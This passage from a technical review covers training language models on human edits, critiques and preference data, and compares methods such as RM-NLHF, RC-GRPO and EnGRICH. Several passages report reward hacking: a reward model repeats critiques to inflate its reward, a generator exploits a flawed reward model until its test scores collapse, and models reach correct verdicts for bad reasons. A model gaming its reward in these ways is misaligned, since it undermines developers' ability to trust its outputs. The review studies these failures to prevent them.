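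Each use of the edits rests on a different assumption. Imitation works well if users edit until the text is good, but a busy user may correct the worst sentence and leave the rest. A preference pair requires only that the edit made the text better. The model that predicts how much a user will edit also learns from drafts that nobody changed, but its predictions may be poor for drafts unlike those it has seen. The researchers prove that none of the methods is best for all users and data, so they train a generator with each method and choose between them during use. For each request, the software takes the average amount of editing each generator's drafts have needed so far and subtracts an allowance, which is larger for generators it has rarely tried. It then picks the generator with the lowest result. In tests with simulated users, this combination beat the individual methods on two writing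 tasks.

Professional edits are scarcer and more thorough. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that language models drafted and trained writers edited, averaging about eight edits each. The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of these paragraphs to train a writing reward model to choose the edited version and predict the two scores. They tested it on 4,729 comparisons of writing quality from five datasets. Its average accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o, which usually chose machine-written text over text by skilled human writers.

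In every training pair, though, the worse text is the machine's untouched draft, so a model could do well by learning to recognise machine writing. That would work on one of the five datasets, which compares human paragraphs with machine imitations. Both the reward model and a commercial AI detector scored nearly 100% on it. On the other four datasets, the reward model averages 68%, o3 63% and the detector 56%. The reward model has thus learned something about quality beyond how to spot machine writing, but its lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four on these datasets. The reward model was no better than chance on comparisons judged by the general public.

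Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the edits to train an editing model, fine-tuning GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to list the weak phrases in a draft, rewrite each one and put the replacements into the text. The editing model produced 20 versions of each of 100 new drafts, and the researchers discarded any version that the reward model scored below the original draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft (average rank 2.26), a random remaining version (2.09) and the highest-scoring version (1.58).

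Selection by the reward model therefore mattered more than the editing. Even the random version had passed the reward model's filter, so an unfiltered edit might have been no better than the draft. The reward model's scores also reflected the size of differences in quality reasonably well. An individual writer agreed with its choice only 55% of the time when two texts scored within half a point of each other, but 80% when they were more than three points apart. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to a paragraph one by one, the typical score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the model had trained only on paragraphs with all the edits or none. The scores could also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, but Chakrabarty and colleagues used them only to choose among finished texts.

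### Feedback and editing while answering

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained two models on the HelpSteer3 data, both starting from Llama 3.3 70B. A feedback model learned to write comments like the annotators', and an edit model learned to revise an answer in response to comments. When a user asks a question, an unmodified generator writes an answer and the feedback model writes ten comments on it. The software discards any comment that calls the answer perfectly helpful and passes up to three others to the edit model, whose revision goes to the user.

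After ordinary fine-tuning on human edits, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. Human editors keep most of an answer, so a model that copies the original predicts most tokens correctly and gets a low loss. FIGA avoids this by giving unchanged tokens no weight. Wang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to prefer a good edit over both an exact copy and an edit that ignored the comments. Reinforcement learning with this reward eliminated the copying.

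With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the system raised the score on Arena-Hard from 62.4 to 74.8, and the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, from 35.0 to 36.9. All three models had the same starting point, so the improvement did not come from a stronger base model. The researchers ran their ablations with a better generator, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B:

| Feedback | Editing | Answer length (characters) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
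|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,200 | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 2,614 | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| Trained model | Trained model, no reinforcement learning | 2,284 | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Trained model | Generator | 2,321 | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Generator | Generator | 3,587 | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| None | Trained model, no reinforcement learning | 2,534 | 67.4 | 84.5 |

The row without feedback provides the control that CH-Wang's experiment lacks, but for editing finished answers rather than training a generator. An edit model that received no comments scored highest on AlpacaEval but made answers slightly worse on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with difficult requests but not with simple ones. That is plausible, since a model can tidy up an easy answer without advice, but the relevant Arena-Hard scores, 86.4 with feedback and 84.5 without, have overlapping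 confidence intervals of about 1.5 points either way.

The system improves further with more computation. The researchers generated eight answers to each prompt, revised each one with up to 16 useful comments, and used a reward model to pick the best result. This scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard. Picking the best of 16 answers without feedback uses about as many tokens and scored 88.5. With a newer selection model, the feedback system scored 92.7 as of 5 March 2025, above DeepSeek R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. The researchers did not try the newer selection model on answers without feedback, so the comparison between 91.0 and 88.5 is a fairer measure of what feedback and editing contribute.

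Annotators compared this system with the generator alone on 44 prompts. They preferred the system's answer on 16 and the generator's on 7, and rated 21 about the same. If each of the 23 preferences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned generators on the system's final answers to about 22,000 prompts, so that a single attempt would benefit from the revisions. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena-Hard, but its training answers began as drafts by Nemotron, which scored 85.0 without any revision. Much of the gain may therefore come from copying a better generator. Fine-tuning Nemotron on revisions of its own answers raised its score from 85.0 to 88.4. Part of that gain must come from selecting the best of eight answers, but the size of that part is unknown because the experiment didn't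 include a generator trained on selected but unrevised answers.

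## Reward models trained on human critiques

The reward models described so far output scores. A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique comparing them, and then names the better one. Writing the critique first lets the model check a figure or count words before it chooses.

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. The outcome reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the critique. A similar reward works well in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number. But a model that guesses which of two answers is better is right half the time, and training then reinforces the critique that came before the correct guess, even if that critique is bad.

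### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. A human annotator preferred the second of two answers because the first never mentioned the game's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, although the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer, but o3 gave three of the annotator's four reasons and o3-mini gave none. o3-mini praised the emoji and clear labels, and credited the second answer with announcing a limit of 100 characters, without checking the length of either answer.

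Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique. They used the validation set of HelpSteer3, which has human comments on every pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each generated critique with the human one by listing the core arguments in both, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves, and counting the matches. A critique counted as flawed if the F1 score for this overlap was 0.5 or lower. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1, a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare for every model tested.

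The researchers validated the automatic measure on 49 critiques they had hand-labelled as correct or flawed. Gemini's overlap scores matched the hand labels for 45 of them, or 92%. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. If the measure mislabels correct and flawed critiques at the same rate, the true rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 21% instead of 26%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 49 critiques were flawed, so it is unclear how accurate always answering "flawed" would be.

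The share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons also depends on how flawed reasons are defined. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found them in only 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, merged three annotators' comments into one reference, then checked whether a critique named the factors that decided the comparison. A critique can pass this check even if it includes an argument missing from the reference, which would lower an F1 score. People who repeated the check on 53 examples largely agreed with Gemini 3 Pro (F1 of 0.90). Both measures were reasonably close to human judgment on small samples, yet one rate is twice the other. These rates are more useful for ranking models under one definition than for estimating how often a model reasons badly.

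### Why the reasons matter when only the verdict counts

When a generative reward model trains a generator, the generator usually receives only a number based on the verdict, not the critique. A right verdict reached for a bad reason therefore causes harm only later, as the generator's answers change. For example, if the better answer in most existing pairs has bullet points, the reward model may come to rely on them and still judge those pairs correctly. A generator trained with that reward model can then learn to earn reward by putting bullet points in bad answers.

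Lai and colleagues report a case that fits this account. Two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave flawed reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. When the researchers trained a copy of the same generator against each model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but scores on independent tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

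They also correlated the generators' final scores with the reward models' benchmark results. Across the three benchmarks, the correlations were 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of pairs with both a right verdict and sound reasons, but only 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy alone. These low figures are largely due to RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models for which the paper lists full generator scores, the correlations come to 0.81–0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65–0.81 for accuracy. The stricter measure still predicts better on every benchmark, but accuracy is a much better predictor than the published correlations suggest.

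Outcome rewards, which score only a model's verdicts, can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a model's critiques contained an average of 25% of the annotators' reasons before training and 21% after training on verdicts alone. The share of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues saw a similar decline in Qwen3-14B, whose rate of flawed reasons rose from 40% to 47% even as its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. The rate of flawed reasons hardly changed in the smaller Qwen3-8B.

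### Rewarding overlap with a human critique

The method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, called RM-NLHF, adds a reward for the critique itself. For a pair with a human critique, it works as follows:

1. The reward model writes eight critiques, each ending in a verdict.
2. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper judge than Gemini, extracts the core arguments from each critique and from the human one. If the human critique names a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, that error is the only human argument that counts.
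3. GPT-5 mini pairs up arguments that have the same meaning and favour the same answer, using each argument once, and calculates F1.
4. A critique in an invalid format earns −1 and a wrong verdict earns 0. A right verdict earns 1, plus a fixed bonus if F1 is above 0.5.
5. GRPO makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the human critique of the sunlight answer names one fatal error, the speed of light. A generated critique with only this argument has an F1 of 1. If it adds a second core argument, precision drops to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67, which still earns the bonus. With a third, precision is 1/3 and F1 is exactly 0.5, so the bonus disappears. This discourages padding, but a critique that correctly identifies three serious faults also loses the bonus if the annotator mentioned only one.

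Rewarding recall alone taught the reward model to list as many faults as it could. With F1, it eventually learned to raise its reward by repeating the same critique, so GPT-5 mini now checks for repetition first and gives repetitive critiques a zero.

Critiques with wrong verdicts earn no bonus because they are almost always flawed. Dropping this condition lowered average accuracy from 63.4% to 62.8%. Rewarding only the reasons is even worse, as Wang, Liu and colleagues found when their model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

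Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs for RM-NLHF had human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicts the reward that a generated critique would have earned if a human critique had been available for comparison. It reads the prompt, both answers and the generated critique, and outputs a number. If the verdict is right, the reward is

1 + max(0, prediction − 1)

so a prediction of 1.3 gives a bonus of 0.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives none. This second model trains only on pairs that have human critiques. It has to keep training alongside the reward model, whose critiques change over time, and a version that the researchers froze at the start became steadily less accurate.

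On seven benchmarks of human preferences and verifiable correctness, the 7-billion-parameter reward model trained this way averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. (The paper's overall figure of 64.8% leaves out one of the seven.) The gain is modest but appears on every benchmark. The critiques changed more visibly, with 4,436 different verbs and adjectives instead of 1,633. "Incorrect" and "unusable" appeared more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

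Wang, Liu and colleagues use a stricter reward, in a method that later work calls RC-GRPO. GPT-5 splits each human critique into separate reasons and drops the vague ones. The reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance, and matches near the top earn more. If there are four human reasons, a model that matches two of them with its first and second reasons earns (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5, while one that matches them with its fourth and fifth earns (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 ≈ 0.16. A wrong verdict reduces the reward to 0. A right verdict with no matching reason also earns 0, whereas under RM-NLHF it still earns 1.

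Training raised the share of the annotators' reasons that appeared in the model's critiques from 25% to 37%. On creative writing, with different annotators, it raised the share only from 24% to 25%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 17%. Much of what the model learned thus seems specific to HelpSteer3, but the added reward did prevent the decline. Average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks was 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with 76.8% and 80.3% when they were trained with outcome rewards.

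### Turning critiques into keypoints

RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO reduce each comparison with a human critique to one number, while *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the critique's separate points. Qwen3.7-Max, a large model from Alibaba, rewrites each human critique as a short list of *keypoints*, which are concrete claims about one of the answers. A keypoint for the sunlight answer might be "Answer B makes the speed of light ten times too low." Two helper models then learn from these lists. One writes keypoints for a new pair of answers without seeing any human critique. The other labels each keypoint as matched if the reward model's critique covers it correctly, missing if the critique omits all or part of it, or incorrect if the critique contradicts it.

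With m matched, u missing and e incorrect keypoints, the score is

precision = m / (m + e), recall = m / (m + u + e), F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three matched, one missing and one incorrect keypoint has a precision of 3/4 = 0.75, a recall of 3/5 = 0.6 and an F1 of 6/9 = 0.67. If it had omitted the incorrect keypoint, F1 would be 6/8 = 0.75, so getting a keypoint wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out. An invented complaint about anything else doesn't affect the score, a problem that RM-NLHF's version of precision partly fixes.

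A critique with the right verdict earns 1 plus half its F1 score, or 1.33 in this example, and one with the wrong verdict earns 0. If all eight critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict, they all earn 0 and GRPO has no training signal. EnGRICH then prompts the reward model to revise one of the failed critiques, given the labelled keypoints but not the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict and earns 1.33, it replaces the failed critique. The group's mean is then 0.17, so the revision has an advantage of 1.17 and the other seven critiques have −0.17. The update raises the probability of the revised critique given only the original input, much as generators learn from revised answers.

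The model that writes the keypoints also continues to train. It gets a higher reward when critiques with correct verdicts score higher under its keypoints than critiques with incorrect ones. On pairs with human critiques, it also has to rank critiques with the same outcome in the order that the human keypoints imply. It can therefore adapt to pairs without human critiques using only preference labels.

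Li and colleagues compared the methods on the same base models, using 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating human critiques (12,000 pairs) | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Outcome reward | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO (12,000 pairs) | 65.86 | 66.60 |
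| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH scores about 3 points higher than the outcome reward with both models and has the highest score on every benchmark. RM-NLHF is slightly above the outcome reward with Qwen and slightly below it with Gemma. Given the benchmark sizes, chance could easily shift an average by half a point, so RM-NLHF and the outcome reward are effectively tied. RM-NLHF's advantage in the original paper may have depended on having three times as many human critiques, or on base models that reason at length before answering. The comparison also puts RC-GRPO at a disadvantage, because it needs a human critique for every pair and so trained on only a fifth of the data. With Qwen, it still did about as well as the outcome reward, but no outcome-reward model was trained on the same 12,000 pairs.

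Imitation was the least effective use of the critiques. Fine-tuning on the annotators' text and verdicts made Qwen worse. It helped Gemma, but less than the outcome reward did. Imitation may have done worse because it teaches a model to write like an annotator without rewarding it for checking the answers. The smaller amount of data may also have contributed.

### Where EnGRICH's gain comes from

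Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. They list the scores by benchmark, and the averages are:

| Version of EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.22 | 70.32 |
| No revision of failed critiques | 68.26 | 69.29 |
| No reward for the critique | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| Critique rewards and revisions only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.19 | 67.36 |
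| Keypoint writer fixed after learning from human critiques | 66.24 | 66.68 |

In the last row, a keypoint writer trained on 12,000 human critiques and then frozen gave the reward model almost no advantage over the plain outcome reward, and with Gemma the result was slightly worse. Nearly all of the 3-point gain depended on training the keypoint writer further, mostly on pairs with only a preference label. The human critiques may still have been a necessary starting point, but keypoints learned from them did not transfer well to other data without this further training.

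The row above it is relevant to a claim about RM-NLHF. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that mixing pairs that have critique rewards with pairs that have only outcome rewards was "catastrophic", worse than using outcome rewards throughout. In EnGRICH, the same kind of mixture scored 1.3 points above the outcome reward with Qwen and almost the same with Gemma. Whether mixing does harm therefore seems to depend on how one scores the critiques.

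A separate experiment varied the number of human critiques while keeping all 60,000 pairs and their labels. As the number rose from 0 to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, benchmark accuracy and the quality of the reward model's critiques both improved consistently, with some of the gain appearing at 3,000. This is the most direct evidence that adding critiques to a fixed set of preferences helps. But Qwen3.7-Max had turned those critiques into keypoints and labels, so the helper models also learned from a much larger model, whereas with no human critiques they started without that training. The experiment therefore cannot separate the annotators' contribution from Qwen3.7-Max's.

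Even the full method produces many flawed critiques. With GPT-5.5 judging by RM-NLHF's definition, the critiques were flawed for 17% of the Gemma model's correct verdicts and 28% of the Qwen model's. Without the reward for the critique, the figures were 26% and 34%.

### Generators trained against these reward models

A generative reward model compares answers in pairs, but GRPO needs a reward for each answer. Li and colleagues had a small generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write eight answers to each prompt and entered them in a tournament in which an answer drops out after two losses. The reward model decided each match, and the final ranks became rewards from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last place. After 100 training steps against each of the Gemma reward models, the generators scored as follows:

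| Reward model's training | IFEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome reward | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

IFEval's prompts contain instructions such as a required length, and software checks the answers. Language models judge the other two tests. EnGRICH's generator leads the outcome-reward generator by 2 to 3 points on each. It is the only generator that improved on IFEval, which suggests that its reward model was better at detecting whether an answer followed instructions. The paper gives no margins of error, and 100 steps may be too few for a generator to exploit a weak reward model, as happened with RRM-32B.

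The earlier papers report larger effects for their own methods. Wang, Liu and colleagues raised a generator's creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 62.0 with outcome-trained verdicts to 69.1 with RC-GRPO. The score on difficult prompts rose only from 19.1 to 21.2, with overlapping confidence intervals. Wang, Wang and colleagues had four language models compare two generators' answers. On average, the judges preferred the generator trained with RM-NLHF 52% of the time and the one trained with outcome-based verdicts 39%. The widest margin from a single judge was 58% to 34%, and the narrowest was 47% to 42%. The RM-NLHF generator also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for length does not explain its lead. None of the three papers had people judge the generators' answers.

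### Critiques written by machines

A strong language model could perhaps write critiques if they mainly need to name the decisive difference between two answers. In 2024, Yu, Chen and colleagues introduced Critic-RM, which trains a reward model on its own critiques, keeping only those that agree with the human preference. In the same year, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues gave reward models critiques from other language models as additional input. Both groups reported more accurate reward models without human critiques.

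*R-Align* applies the idea to generative reward models trained by reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference critique for every training pair. For HelpSteer3, it merges the human annotators' comments. For the other datasets, it is given only a label showing which answer is better, and it generates an explanation. A checking model then compares each of the reward model's critiques with the reference. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and the critique identifies the same decisive factors as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

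With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, this lowered the rate of flawed reasons on HelpSteer3 to 29%, compared with 47% with outcome rewards. A generator trained against it averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 with outcome rewards. With Qwen3-8B, the generator averages were 59.7 and 57.6. Largely machine-written references can therefore improve both the critiques and the generator. Lai and colleagues did not train separate versions on the human-derived and machine-written references, so we don't know how much of the gain came from HelpSteer3's annotators.

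When Gemini 3 Pro writes a critique from a human label, the prompt tells it not to pick a winner itself and, if it finds no important difference, to justify the label with minor factors such as tone or formatting. On PPE-Preference, one of the three benchmarks in the study, the model's own verdicts match the human labels only 63% of the time, so in more than a third of the reference critiques there it has to defend an answer it would have rejected. Some of these critiques may be right, since a label can help the model notice a fault it had missed, but others are probably rationalisations of a noisy preference.

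Lai and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice because advanced models converge on the reference reasons. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rates of flawed reasons, between 2% and 6%, but it also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. Better evidence comes from GPT-5, a model from another company, which in its reasoning mode gave flawed reasons for 3% to 12% of its correct verdicts.

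### What human critiques add

Human critiques help a model to check other critiques. In the validation on 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly when it saw only the prompt, the answers and the generated critique, and 92% when it could compare core arguments with a human critique. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The samples are tiny, but the differences are large and suggest that the annotators had noticed things the models overlooked.

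Wang, Liu and colleagues go further and argue that people will have to write such critiques for the foreseeable future. The best of the 19 models they tested included only about 40% of the annotators' reasons in its critiques. But they don't report how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would give. If people who criticise chatbot answers agree as little as the translators who marked errors (an F1 of about 0.3), 40% could be close to the human level. HelpSteer3 has comments from several annotators on each answer, so researchers could measure this agreement without collecting new data.

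Human critiques also miss errors, and a reward based on overlap with them penalizes a reward model for finding what the annotator missed. If the annotator overlooked the wrong speed of light and complained about the irrelevant clause, a reward model that found the real error would lose its bonus. Such omissions are probably common, since Saunders and colleagues' contractors found more flaws when they had model-written critiques to help them. A better reference might come from having a model propose faults and a person accept or reject each one.

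Wang, Wang and colleagues say that human critiques may prove unnecessary. One could test this by running EnGRICH twice on the same 60,000 pairs. For the 12,000 critiqued pairs, one run would take the keypoints from the annotators' critiques, and the other from Qwen3.7-Max's reading of the answers. The larger model would have the same role in both runs, so any difference between the reward models would come from what the annotators wrote.

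## Comparisons with coarser feedback at equal cost

Shepherd's vendor charged $8 per example, so $10,000 would buy 1,250 critiques at that price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human preference pair costs about $1.30, so the same money would buy roughly 7,700 pairs. Few of the experiments described so far show which is the better purchase, because most compare the two kinds of feedback on equal numbers of outputs or leave out the costs.

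The usual argument for detailed feedback is that it carries more information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* describes a preference label as a single bit per output, and text feedback as richer than a score yet cheaper than a demonstration. But the extra time needed to give detailed feedback varies widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to judge each item and then about five minutes to explain each judgment aloud, so one explained judgment took as long as about six plain ones. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators needed only 9% more time to mark and explain spans than to make a plain choice.

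### What a fair test holds equal

A fair test gives both kinds of feedback the same annotator time or the same money. Time is the safer measure because prices differ so much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the same budget would buy between two and thirteen times as many pairs as it would at Banerjee's estimate. If a language model turns comments into revisions, the budget should also include the cost of running it.

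The prompts and the starting model should also be the same, since a generator with more faults has more to gain from any feedback. The training loss is harder to equalise. A marked span does not fit the pairwise loss, and converting it into a preference pair may discard the detail being tested. Researchers can convert all the feedback into pairs, or use the loss that suits each kind of feedback and put equal effort into tuning both. Ideally they would report the results of both approaches.

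The choice of judge can reverse the outcome. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge model chose revisions based on user feedback over a baseline, by 51.0% to 37.6%. But it chose revisions made without the feedback over those made with it, by 57.3% to 28.9%. Without the second comparison, the gain from revising would have looked like a gain from the feedback.

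An experiment that compares careful critiques with randomly chosen pairs favours the critiques, so the pairwise comparisons need a good design too. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that choosing pairs at random wastes annotations. Their best method arranges comparisons as a Swiss tournament and picks the pairings likely to be most informative, and it did significantly better on tight budgets.

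Finally, feedback types should be compared at several budgets, because the result can depend on the budget. Banerjee and colleagues did this for human and machine-made preference pairs, using the same training procedure and judge throughout. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on human preferences between summaries, its win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% with 230 pairs ($300), recovered with about 6,000, and reached 53% with 12,000 ($15,000). A test at $300 alone would have suggested that these preferences do harm. The machine-made pairs cost one or two cents each and did at least as well as the human ones at every budget where the researchers tried both, so they are a serious alternative to any human feedback, coarse or detailed.

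### Why the number of pairs misleads

CH-Wang's stepwise edits took 9% more time than a plain comparison and gave about nine preference pairs, instead of one, for every two answers that an annotator read. But the nine pairs share a prompt, an annotator and a reviser. If the annotator dislikes bullet points, that preference may affect all of them.

Suppose that m labels from one source have a correlation of ρ with one another. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent labels:

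effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For nine pairs:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of labels | The same, per unit of annotator time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand pairs from the same source would provide no more information than two independent ones. The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for training a language model, and CH-Wang and colleagues did not measure the correlation. Cutting their stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the Elo rating from human judges by only 14 points, which suggests that the correlation is high or that returns diminish quickly for some other reason. The advantage over plain comparisons therefore seems to come from what the pairs contain.

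Coarse feedback can be overcounted too. In a ranking of nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours already imply the other 28.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2024

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten students, most of them future translators or interpreters, mark errors in some machine translations of TED talks and correct others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. The researchers then fine-tuned the English–German translation system on roughly 1,000 sentences of each kind. They also trained a version on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as long to produce as the markings. TER counts the edits needed to reach a reference translation, so lower is better, while BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with the reference.

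| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Markings | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Markings reduced to one score per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

For the same annotation time, markings beat corrections on two measures and tied on the third, but this advantage appeared only after about five and a half hours. The location of the errors mattered surprisingly little. One score per sentence, computed from the share of marked words, was only 0.2 TER points worse than the markings themselves, and random markings achieved over a third of the improvement. An annotator could probably score a sentence faster than mark its words, so scoring might have worked better for the same annotation time, but Kreutzer and colleagues did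 not collect scores directly.

In dialogue, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, collected several kinds of feedback on each turn of a conversation. Crowd workers talked to chatbots that search the internet. After every reply they said whether it was satisfactory. If it was not, they wrote what was wrong, chose which component had failed (the search query, the use of the results or the reply itself) and supplied a correction for it. The table shows the percentage of good replies, according to crowd workers, after training two chatbots from Meta:

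| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Satisfactory or not, used to rerank replies | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Satisfactory or not, used with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to each component | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Component corrections and satisfactory or not, with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

DIRECTOR adds a second output layer to the generator to predict whether each possible next token suits a satisfactory reply. With SeeKeR, using this method to learn from yes-or-no ratings worked better than training on corrected replies, but corrected replies worked better with BlenderBot 2. Written comments did worse than corrected replies with both models, but the researchers used the comments indirectly, by training the chatbot to reproduce them.

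These results do not show which kind of feedback works better for the same annotation effort. The yes-or-no labels cover all 38,523 chatbot turns in the first training set, whereas only 6,601 turns have a corrected reply. But a click takes much less time than writing a reply, and Xu, Ung and colleagues did not equalise the effort. SeeKeR's result still counts against the assumption that more detailed feedback is better, since the yes-or-no labels beat corrected replies even without an adjustment for the lower effort each label takes.

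In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow using human judgments on 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. To test whether specific rules work better than one general rule against harmful statements, they had raters judge the same conversations both ways. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule.

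The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same conversations to predict whether the chatbot had broken any rule. One took the text of each rule as input and made a separate prediction for each, while the other made a single overall prediction. The AUC, the chance of ranking a random conversation with a violation above a random one without, was 0.85 for the per-rule classifier and 0.77 for the overall one. With half the data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69, so the per-rule classifier did better with half the conversations than the overall one did with all of them.

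Both classifiers learned from the expensive rule-by-rule judgments, though. A developer who asked only the general question could afford to collect judgments on many more conversations. The single-verdict classifier gained 0.08 when its data doubled, and another gain of that size would bring it even with the other classifier. General verdicts are noisier, so this might take more than one doubling. The specific rules also miss some harms. At least 19 of 566 conversations in which people tried to provoke harm of any kind contained harms that no specific rule covered.

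In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) report a negative result for image generation. They trained one reward model directly on people's overall ratings of about 5,000 images. Other reward models first predicted attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined these into an overall score. The direct model predicted held-out human ratings better for the same number of images, and its lead was larger at equal cost, assuming that rating each attribute costs as much as giving an overall rating. When each kind of reward model picked images from a generator's samples, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute-based model's 24.9%, and were otherwise unsure.

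A second experiment replaced human preferences with a fixed rule based on three attributes. The fine-grained reward model outperformed the direct one when it was given these three attributes. Adding five irrelevant attributes changed its performance little, but using only the irrelevant ones made it much worse. The combined score uses only the listed attributes, so the model depends on someone choosing the right ones in advance.

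The study is limited as evidence about human feedback because AI models supplied all the attribute labels, which may not match what people see. Its equal-cost assumption also overstates how long attribute judgments take. When people later compared images, the eight judgments of image quality took 186 seconds together, about 3.5 times as long as an overall judgment (52.7 seconds), rather than eight times.

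### Designers with equal time for each method

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair test. The researchers asked 21 professional designers to judge screens coded by Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, spending ten and a half minutes on each of four feedback methods, in random order. The designers chose the better of two screens, wrote comments on a screen, drew boxes on it and attached comments to them (which the researchers call sketching), or revised it in design software.

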